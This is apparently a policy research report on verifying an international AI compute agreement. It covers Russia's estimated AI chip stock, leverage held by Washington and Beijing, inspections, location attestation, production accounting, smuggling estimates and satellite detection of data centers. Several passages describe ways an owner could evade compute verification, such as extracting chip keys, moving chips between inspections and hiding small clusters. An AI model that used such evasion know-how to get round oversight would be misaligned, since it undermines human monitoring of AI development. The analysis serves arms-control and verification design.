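A fair range for Russia's AI compute is 3,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, with 10,000 as a rough central guess. The Russia Program reports that Russian data centers had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid connections in April 2024. That could power more than a million H100s, but most of it serves ordinary computing, so it doesn't narrow the range. Even 30,000 would be small by American standards. Colossus 1, a single American cluster, has 200,000 GPUs, according to the State of AI Report.

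### The drone strikes of October 2026

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir within four nights. Sasovo housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed Galushkin. Four specialists believed that the attacks had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). They reasoned that the cooling system, which draws in outside air, could carry soot to the boards even from a fire in another part of the building. Soot conducts electricity, so it could short-circuit them.

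Yandex maintains that the machines are undamaged and that it is moving them to new sites, CNews reported on October 26. Neither account deserves much confidence, because Yandex has a motive to reassure its customers and the specialists had no access to the buildings. If the specialists are right, Russia has lost the use of about three-quarters of its published compute. The facilities hit that month held roughly 11% of the country's data-center capacity of all kinds, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

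A chip register would work badly for data centres under attack. If Yandex moved machines to protect them, it could hardly give the 14 days' notice that the MIRI draft requires. Russia would also have to let foreign inspectors into the damaged halls to have burned-out chips removed from the register.

### What Washington could still take away

The United States froze the American assets of VTB and Sber in 2022 and banned AI chip sales to Russia, so nearly all of L in the leverage test is already used up. The gray market is one of the few things the United States could still cut off. If it now supplies 50 servers a year with eight H100-class chips each, those 400 chips would be worth about $12 million at 2025 prices before the middlemen's markup. Losing them would inconvenience a bank but wouldn't change the Kremlin's mind about secrecy.

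Washington has somewhat more leverage over computing outside Russia. After the drone attacks, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate to host Russian computing. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin in November that Sber and Yandex were welcome there, AsiaOne reported. A month earlier, Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips. At eight chips per server, the full order would provide roughly 5,500 H100-equivalents, more than three times the combined capacity of the five published Russian machines.

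Nothing public suggests that Freedom Holding plans to rent to Russians, and its founder has renounced his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties to the country. If a Kazakh operator wanted Russian tenants, the November rule on remote access would cover them as it does Chinese ones. Kazakhstan also wants to keep buying from Nvidia. It is the only country to have joined both the American and the Chinese international AI initiatives, and Washington is signaling that Kazakhstan may have to choose, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Washington could therefore probably get a declaration of Russian use of compute in Kazakhstan, but it would not cover chips in Sasovo.

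The United States could still apply broader economic pressure, as it did in October 2025 when the Treasury sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. But Washington has used such measures to influence the war in Ukraine, so it would have to weigh seeking a concession on chips against seeking one on territory or a ceasefire. An American president is unlikely to prioritize counting perhaps 10,000 H100-equivalents.

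### What Washington could offer

Rewards look more promising, because Russian owners badly want chips. A vice president of the state telecom company Rostelecom estimated that Russia will need 70,000 graphics processors by 2030, www1.ru reported. Supplying the 60,000 it still lacks as H100s would cost about $1.9 billion, and Washington could release them in batches as Russia declared what it already had.

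This would be a strange bargain, though. Washington would be multiplying the compute of a country that is adapting Nvidia parts for drones, just to learn the size of a fairly small stock. Congress would almost certainly object. A 2017 law lets it review any significant easing of sanctions on Russia, so Moscow would have reason to doubt that a president could keep the US side of the bargain.

The Russia Program recommends a milder offer of open American models and predictable rules for civilian software, with restrictions kept on hardware for military use. It argues that isolating Russia completely pushes the country toward Chinese technology and closes one of Washington's last channels of influence. The offer might preserve some influence over Russian developers in ten years' time, but it wouldn't get an owner to declare its compute, because an owner that refused could still download the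 models.

Easing sanctions could also weaken a threat that already limits Russia's chip supply. Russia explored moving production of its Baikal and Elbrus processors, which TSMC used to make, to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. According to The Russia Program, Chinese manufacturers are unwilling because they fear secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners who deal with a sanctioned country. If Washington lifted that threat as a reward for declarations, Chinese factories could start supplying Russia, which would then have more chips to declare.

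### What Beijing could withhold

China could refuse to supply Russia with AI chips, block Russian purchases of stakes in Chinese chip factories, and stop traders from passing on Western hardware. Russian buyers would then have few alternatives. In March 2022, an analyst told Fortune (2022) that Russia was the "minor partner" in AI and had a weak bargaining position because "they have nowhere to go, and the Chinese know that".

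This threat is weaker than it sounds for now, because Huawei isn't yet sending a large supply of Ascend chips that Beijing could cut off. Huawei planned to ship the training version of the Ascend 950 only in the last quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Beijing's leverage would grow if Sber got the chips it wants, since the bank would then need spare parts, software updates and the next generation. If Beijing intends to ask for declarations, it should set that condition before the first big delivery, when Sber would lose the whole delivery by refusing.

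China's wider economic power over Russia is great. It is Russia's largest trading partner and the biggest buyer of its crude oil, and it supplies many of the electronic parts for Russian weapons. A serious threat to any of these would get the Kremlin's attention, but China would risk losing a cheap source of energy and a partner with which it shares a border of more than 4,000 kilometers.

### Whether Beijing would press Moscow

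There is some evidence that China might press Russia. In November 2022, when Russia was hinting that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Xi publicly opposed their use or threatened use. He was willing to embarrass Putin over a danger that China shared, and an uncontrolled AI system could also be a shared danger. China has also bargained hard when its own money was involved, holding out for years over the price of gas from a proposed second pipeline through Siberia.

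Chinese companies sometimes refuse Russian business. During 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or rejected payments from Russia after Washington threatened foreign banks that helped its arms industry. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese chip firms to observe the sanctions on Russia because they had seen what American sanctions did to Huawei. But these cases are weak evidence of how Beijing would act, because the companies were afraid of Washington. The Chinese government didn't order them to stop and has never joined the sanctions.

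The evidence on the other side is more direct. Foreign Minister Wang Yi reportedly told the European Union's foreign policy chief in July 2025 that China could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States would then turn its full attention to China. If China reasons this way, it won't readily weaken Russia to satisfy an American request. The two countries are also moving closer commercially. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* argues that American export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade alliance between them.

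The small size of Russia's stock could make Beijing either more or less willing to press Moscow for a declaration. Beijing might see declaring 10,000 H100-equivalents as a small favor to ask of Moscow in return for American concessions elsewhere, or it might decide that so few chips are not worth a quarrel. The second seems more likely unless Washington makes the declaration of Russian chips a condition of a deal that Beijing badly wants.

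Beijing could give Washington a list of what Chinese companies have shipped to Russia, including VTB's new processors. It could compile the list from its own customs and factory records, so it would not need Russia's consent. Beijing would be admitting to a trade that Washington may want to punish, so it would probably first ask for a promise of no new sanctions. The list would also leave out everything that reached Russia through India or Kazakhstan.

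### Moscow's reasons to refuse

Since October 2026 Russia has had an unusually good reason to keep its data centers off any shared list. The United States has given Ukraine intelligence for its strikes on Russia, so the Kremlin would expect any coordinates it sent to Washington to reach Ukraine's drone operators. Sber and Yandex already treat information about their data centers as confidential, and did not say publicly whether they would move services abroad after the decree. Yandex might value a promise that Ukraine would not strike declared civilian sites more than new chips, but only Ukraine could make that promise.

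Putin made a very similar argument about nuclear inspections when he suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty in February 2023. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine attack strategic air bases. Russia had already stopped American inspections in August 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia refused inspectors under a treaty that gave it the same rights in America, so it seems unlikely to accept them under an arrangement that others wrote.

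An honest declaration would also expose suppliers. Serial numbers would let Nvidia and BIS trace each H200 in a Sprut XL to its first buyer, and from there to the middleman who resold it. Each entry in the register could therefore close another supply route. An amnesty would have to cover traders in other countries as well as the Russian owners, and bind both the Treasury and BIS.

Russian officials don't seem to have said publicly whether they would declare AI chips or admit inspectors to data centers. Their broader statements on AI aren't encouraging. In December 2023 Putin argued that nobody could stop AI development, so Russia should try to lead it. A year later only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a United Nations resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 Putin called "critical dependence on foreign AI systems" unacceptable, as Sokolov records.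 Russia's first federal AI law took effect in September 2026 and makes technological independence a national goal, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad*.

Moscow negotiated every major nuclear arms treaty with Washington as an equal, but under the MIRI draft, Russia would report to a council led by the United States and China. The Kremlin could see such a deal as two rivals agreeing to run the world's AI without it. It could then refuse to join until it got a seat on the council, sanctions relief or concessions over Ukraine. The fewer chips Russia has, the less it gives up by agreeing, so the main obstacle to including it could be political.

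Moscow would gain something from joining. Sokolov reports that a Russian government-backed monitoring center put the country three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. A deal that slowed the two leaders would keep that gap from widening, and Russia would give up little because it can't train the largest models anyway. *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* (Ostrovsky, 2026, in TIME) describes the Kremlin's investment in training AI specialists, which does little to relieve the hardware shortage. If the shortage continues, Russian leaders may come to see limits on everyone's compute as in their interest. They could still support limits on others while refusing to be inspected themselves.

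### Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea are also under heavy American sanctions and rely on China. Neither has disclosed an AI supercomputer close to the size of Chervonenkis, though secrecy makes their actual computing capacity hard to judge.

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large supply, local shortages | Frequent shortages | Very little |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | None known | Yes |
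| Security Council veto | Yes | No | No |
| Reliance on China | Largest trading partner | Buys most of its oil exports | Nearly all official trade |

The most practical difference between Russia and Iran or North Korea is electricity supply. The 2.6 gigawatts connected to Russian data centers in 2024 was only about 1% of the country's generating capacity. Finding a site for a 60-megawatt data center in Moscow or St. Petersburg can still take up to three years, and Putin named electricity and the grid as bottlenecks in November. But a government determined to run a large cluster could build it near a Siberian dam, as cryptocurrency miners have done. By contrast, Iran has had to close offices and factories during blackouts, and a big data center in North Korea would take a noticeable share of the national supply.

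Russia's nuclear weapons rule out any serious threat to seize or bomb its data centers. North Korea's arsenal gives it some of the same protection, but Iran has no such protection, as Israel and the United States showed when they bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran and North Korea also have close ties to China. If anything, Beijing could press them more easily than it could press Russia, because each needs Chinese trade far more than China needs theirs.

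Russia, unlike Iran and North Korea, can veto Security Council resolutions. Washington and Beijing could in principle ask the Council to require declarations from Iran or North Korea and to punish a refusal, but Russia could block any such resolution against itself or the other two. A deal that antagonized Moscow might therefore leave all three countries outside the register.

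## Checking declarations and looking for undeclared chips

If an owner declares 10,000 chips at a data center in Johor and keeps another 3,000 somewhere else, an inspector in Johor will find nothing wrong. To find the other 3,000, the inspector's government needs other sources of evidence, such as factory records, satellite images or an informer.

Governments have to be good at both checking declarations and looking for undeclared chips, because a cheater will choose whichever way of cheating is least likely to be caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, concludes that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part.

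### Counting chips at a declared site

Physical inspections need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by MIRI researchers, estimated in November 2024 that governments with enough political will could have them running in less than a year.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered serial numbers instead of every one. If 1% of the registered chips were missing from a large site, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If 10% were missing, a sample of 29 would give about the same chance. The inspectors would have to draw the sample themselves after arriving, so that the owner couldn't prepare for it.

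A sample can confirm that the listed chips are present, but it can't rule out undeclared chips in the building, so inspectors would also need to walk through the building with its floor plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI data centers.

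*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. That might be enough to cover the largest AI sites in one country, but not a register that starts at 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to choose most sites at random and keep some visits for places they suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice, are a model for visits to suspected sites.

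### Between visits

An owner could move chips out the day after an inspection. To prevent this, inspectors could leave cameras inside the building and monitor everything that goes through the gates. START I provided for continuous monitoring of this kind at certain facilities. The MIRI survey estimated that governments could set up jointly monitored gates at AI data centers in less than two years.

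The IAEA also puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material, so that inspectors can tell from a broken or substituted seal that someone has opened the container. Seals would be awkward on working AI servers, because technicians have to open the servers to replace failed parts. They would work better on storerooms for spare and broken chips, and cameras and gate checks would cover the rest.

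*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online, advises against relying on seals or on keys inside chips as the only defense, because nobody can be sure what a hostile state's engineers can do. It proposes cameras, sensors or guards from varied backgrounds, backed by random inspections. It also notes that inspectors have an advantage, because a government that wants to cheat while appearing to comply has to fool them every time. If each visit has a 20% chance of catching the cheating, five independent visits together have a 67% chance.

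Innocent faults would also set off alarms. If 10 million chips reported their status once a day and one in a thousand reports failed for technical reasons, inspectors would get 10,000 false alarms a day. According to the working draft, an agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every such fault as cheating. But if they dismissed every fault, a cheater could pass off real violations as faults. The parties would need to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

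The MIRI draft agreement would have inspectors count the declared chips and continuously verify what they are doing. Scher and colleagues note that monitors at the edge of a site can get some clues about this from its power draw, heat and network traffic. A first US–China register could leave out checks on what the chips are doing, since its purpose would be to establish how many there are and where.

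### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location attestation could replace some visits. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so

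maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 2 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through a straight optical fiber, where light travels at roughly two-thirds of its full speed. The 2-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in, or even whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore. Timing the chip's replies to servers in other cities can narrow the area, because each reply sets a maximum distance from that server.

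Timing a chip's reply to a server can prove that the chip is near the server but not that it is far away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested network. Time spent signing the reply also makes the chip look farther away than it is, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to its maximum possible distance. To reach the 20-mile accuracy that Georgetown researchers consider the best available, all such delays would have to total no more than about a fifth of a millisecond.

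These checks work only if the secret key stays in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer correctly even if the real chip were on another continent. Nvidia's H100 has a key of this kind, but according to the MIRI survey, existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states. The survey's 2024 estimate was that location checks based on timed signals were two to four years away. Nvidia's plan to require such checks from some cloud firms suggests that the timing part is nearly ready for commercial use, but it gives little indication of whether the key would survive an attack by a government.

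Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to enclose existing chips in tamper-proof cases with a separate security processor. According to the MIRI survey, the cases would take an estimated one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Installing them would require physical access to every chip, so the chips would have to be found first.

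Huawei could build a similar key into its own chips, but Washington would have to trust that Huawei had kept no copies, and Beijing would have the same worry about Nvidia. For now, location attestation is best used as an extra check between inspections. It works only while the owner keeps the chip online, so if an owner withdraws from the arrangement and disconnects its chips, the other parties know only where those chips were when they last responded.

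### Subtracting declarations from production

To find undeclared chips, governments can begin with the number of chips that factories have made:

missing chips = made − declared − exported outside the arrangement − scrapped − documented losses

Suppose factories have made an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents of chips. Owners have declared 17 million, another 2 million have gone to countries outside the arrangement, and 500,000 have been destroyed or lost. That leaves 500,000 unaccounted for. But if the production estimate is 5% too high, the true total is about 19 million and the gap is entirely an accounting error.

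In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered an error of this size in its own data. It estimates total chip sales from financial reports, company disclosures and other evidence (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*), then divides the chips among owners (*AI Chip Owners*). It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other", which inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, according to its record of changes. The error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

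Governments could use serial numbers from the factories to match each chip made to a declaration or a certificate of destruction. Investigators would then have a list of unmatched chips to look for and their first buyers, which would be far more useful than the difference between two large totals.

Without serial numbers, even small percentage errors can hide a lot of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A 5% error in that figure would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the central guess for all AI compute in Russia.

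Someone also has to check the factories' own figures. The MIRI survey counts fewer than 20 plants that make leading AI chips, so inspectors could visit all of them. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A plant that reported far less than this maximum would have to explain the difference.

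### Customs and supplier records

Customs records can reveal chips that left the legal supply chain after the factory. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries can classify the same shipment differently or disagree about where it came from. But an analyst can compare the records without any owner's cooperation.

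The method depends on the quality of the records that transit countries keep. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips. He said Washington was concerned that servers might "suddenly move to another ship" instead of going to their intended data centers. Washington had to ask because American export records stop at the first destination.

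Suppliers can compare what they sold with what they find on site. Nvidia cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across the sites of Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000. The gap is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the total. Epoch AI lists these chips among its alleged diversions, but its model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. Production accounting would turn up many similar discrepancies that nobody outside the company involved could explain.

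### Estimating what was smuggled into China

The best current estimate of smuggling into China combines two kinds of evidence. Epoch AI first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up about 90% of this total. One is Megaspeed. In the other, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of it reached China.

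Epoch AI then guessed that investigators and journalists had found 25% of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That range puts the true total between 1.25 and 10 times the known cases. After adjusting for doubtful allegations, Epoch AI got a median estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

The other evidence comes from sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gave a median of about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the overall median of 660,000.

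| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

These figures are not fully independent, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI based part of its own model on the same work. The data are also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

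C4ADS traced diverted chips through six months of government records and trade data. It expects its findings to be too low because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Actual smuggling is therefore probably well above the known cases, but nobody can say by how much. If Beijing declared a national total that was 300,000 H100-equivalents too low, Washington could not prove it from these estimates.

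### What satellite images can show

Most large AI data centers have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, and they tend to have lines of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts look for the three together, because a warehouse or factory may resemble a data center in other ways. They can then estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and its computing power from the chips its owner was probably buying at the time.

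The cooling method works fairly well when analysts identify the equipment correctly. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooler for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

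Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both the world total and the amount in the database are uncertain. This is a large share for a small research group working mainly from public sources, but it doesn't mean that a hidden site has a 46% chance of being found, because most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch AI often learned of a site from the news and only then looked for it in satellite images.

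Epoch AI's data are less complete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used them to compare countries, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Intelligence agencies presumably cover more because they have better satellites and other sources, but they don't publish how much they cover.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite images on two sites whose locations were already public. One was a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame still looked incomplete in August. An inspector could use the same method to check a government's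 claim that it had stopped building a data center.

The other site was Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis. The study identified a third substation and inferred from its size that it could supply about 150 megawatts, roughly the figure the local utility later announced. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there in April 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for 15. By October, a satellite image showed only 12. Estimates of the site's total power based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. An error of that size could hide tens of thousands of chips, even at a known site.

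A Federation of American Scientists study concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown. Infrared images, which show heat, may help. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters across. However, the study leaves infrared to future research, and heat alone may not identify a data center because many factories are also hot.

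### Power data and small sites

Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly estimating a site's computing from its electricity use. A cooperative host state could hand over the utility's records. If the host refuses, a foreign government would need to get them through espionage.

Small sites are much harder to pick out. The MIRI survey calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. It cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would attract little attention. The computing that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, and at that rate the same computing power would need only about 2.3 megawatts after two years.

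Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. At the MIRI survey's rate of about 1.2 kilowatts per H100, one 100-megawatt site could power about 83,000 H100s. The central guess is that all of Russia has 10,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips were H100s, they would need only 12 megawatts, less than 0.5% of the power connected to Russian data centers in 2024. Neither satellite images nor national power statistics are likely to reveal a cluster of that size.

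### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work at a hidden site know things that no satellite can show. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure things such as power use
4. Whistleblower programs
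5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence activities

The RAND paper gives no dates for when each layer would be ready. According to the paper, governments could use the last three with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. That research had little funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, enough to buy about 130 H100s.

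Training a leading model has usually taken many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Anyone working on a secret project of that size might report a violation, as might an electrician or a supplier. But a state can restrict the project to people it trusts, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Paying whistleblowers could help find undeclared chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues note that three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer money shared $83 million. A reward of 10% of the value of an undeclared cluster of 5,000 H100s would be about $15 million. That might tempt a technician in Singapore, but one in Moscow would also have to consider a possible treason charge.

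Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared chips without a formal program or the host's permission. They have often given the IAEA evidence of violations that its own inspectors had missed. But an agency that intercepts a message about a hidden data center may be unwilling to share the message, and Beijing would have little reason to accept an American accusation without seeing the evidence.

### Starting at the factory or searching for sites

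The MIRI survey argues that governments should mainly track chips from the factory and use searches for hidden data centers as a supplement. Almost every advanced AI chip comes from one of a few plants. Searches could miss violators, because developers can increasingly train one model across several distant sites and may not need a building large enough to attract attention. Searches would also waste effort, because more than 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI. Some of the buildings searched would hold classified government networks unrelated to an AI agreement.

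This argument is strong for new chips but much weaker for those already sold, because no government recorded where they all went. Governments could reconstruct part of the history from sales records and ask each buyer to produce its chips or explain what happened to them, but some buyers no longer exist and others were front companies from the start.

Chips sold before the register began would become a smaller share of total computing power if production kept growing. The computing power sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the older chips would make up only 16% of it after two years. But they would still work, and their share would be larger if an arrangement restricted production.

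Chips made in China are a different problem because Beijing controls access to the factories. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output as equal in computing power to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, according to the Hudson Institute. That is roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, and customs records can't narrow the range.

If Beijing admitted inspectors to its chip plants, Washington could track Huawei's new chips as closely as Nvidia's. Otherwise, Washington would have to rely on intelligence and on what it could learn about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment and memory. Factory access would therefore be one of the most valuable things American negotiators could ask for. China could reasonably expect the same access to the plants that supply Nvidia, most of which are in Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as its territory,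 so even wording such a clause would be difficult.

The best plan is probably to start recording new chips immediately and to use searches for large sites, where images and power data work best. According to the MIRI survey, searches could be effective if only data centers with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Below that size, factory records and informers are more likely to help.

### What still works on a holdout

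Wasil and colleagues separate methods a government can use alone from those that need special chips or the suspected country's permission. The table uses a similar test for the case where an owner refuses to declare and its country supports the refusal.

| Method | Needs the owner's or host's consent? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, seals and cameras | Yes | Nothing without entry |
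| Location attestation | Yes, while the chip is in use | The last place a chip answered |
| Production accounting | No, but chipmakers must cooperate | How many chips are missing |
| Customs and financial records | No, if trading partners share theirs | Routes and middlemen |
| Satellite and infrared images | No | Large sites and new construction |
| Power data | Usually, except through espionage | Unusually large loads |
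| Whistleblowers and intelligence | No | Particular sites, if a source exists |

In Russia's case, Washington could start with Nvidia's serial numbers and ask countries such as India to account for the servers that arrived there. Chips that their registered buyers could not produce might have gone to Russia, though some would have gone to China instead. Beijing could add a list of what Chinese companies had shipped. Together, these records could give a rough upper limit on the number of chips that had entered Russia through known routes, without any declaration from Russia. They would not show which building the chips were in or whether they still worked.

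## Measuring how much a gap weakens verification

To judge how worried to be about 300,000 missing chips, a government has to work out what the chips could compute, who could use them and whether its partner has anything to do with them.

### From missing chips to training runs

The calculation starts with the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly 3% of all the compute in the world at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. Taking a round 20 million, and the 1.5% that Plan A would leave untracked, the gap is

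0.015 × 20,000,000 = 300,000 H100-equivalents

A chip in training never reaches its rated speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Suppose each H100-equivalent manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its 16-bit rating. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the missing chips could perform

300,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^26 operations

The missing chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 2.3 hours, and in 90 days they would perform more than 900 times that many. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The missing chips could match it in 48 days. Newer models may have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a run five times the size of Grok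 4's would take the missing chips eight months.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. At the 8-bit rate that Scher and colleagues use, the chips would do 2.5 times as much computation. The stock has also grown since 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of 22 million grew at that rate through 2026, it would reach about 57 million, and 1.5% of that would be about 860,000.

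A gap of 1.5% is also much smaller than the error in public estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so Plan A's target only makes sense with serial numbers from the factories.

Missing chips also don't all belong to one project. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases ranges from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro employees, whose servers held about 80,000. One vendor told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer with 300 H100s would need 96 days to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations and 132 years to match Grok 4's training compute. A thousand such buyers could each break that limit without any of them training a leading model.

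The table applies the same arithmetic to several amounts of compute, including the estimated range for Russia.

| Undeclared compute | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine the size of Yandex's Chervonenkis | 500 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 58 days | 79 years |
| Russia, low | 3,000 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 10 days | 13 years |
| Russia, central | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
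| Russia, high | 30,000 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 23 hours | 16 months |
| A large covert project | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 1.5% of 20 million | 300,000 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 hours | 48 days |

All the times apply only if the chips work together on one task, which would be hard for a Russian stock divided among banks, universities and the army.

### A holdout's own projects

Undeclared chips in a holdout state (one that openly refuses to declare) can do harm in three ways. The holdout can use them for its own AI projects. A signatory can place or rent chips there to escape limits it accepted at home. And the signatories can come to suspect each other because neither can explain the chips.

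Russia's own projects look dangerous or negligible depending on the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Russia's estimated 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat that training in under two weeks, which would clearly breach the MIRI draft if Russia had signed it. But Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone had the use of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least 100 times Russia's total.

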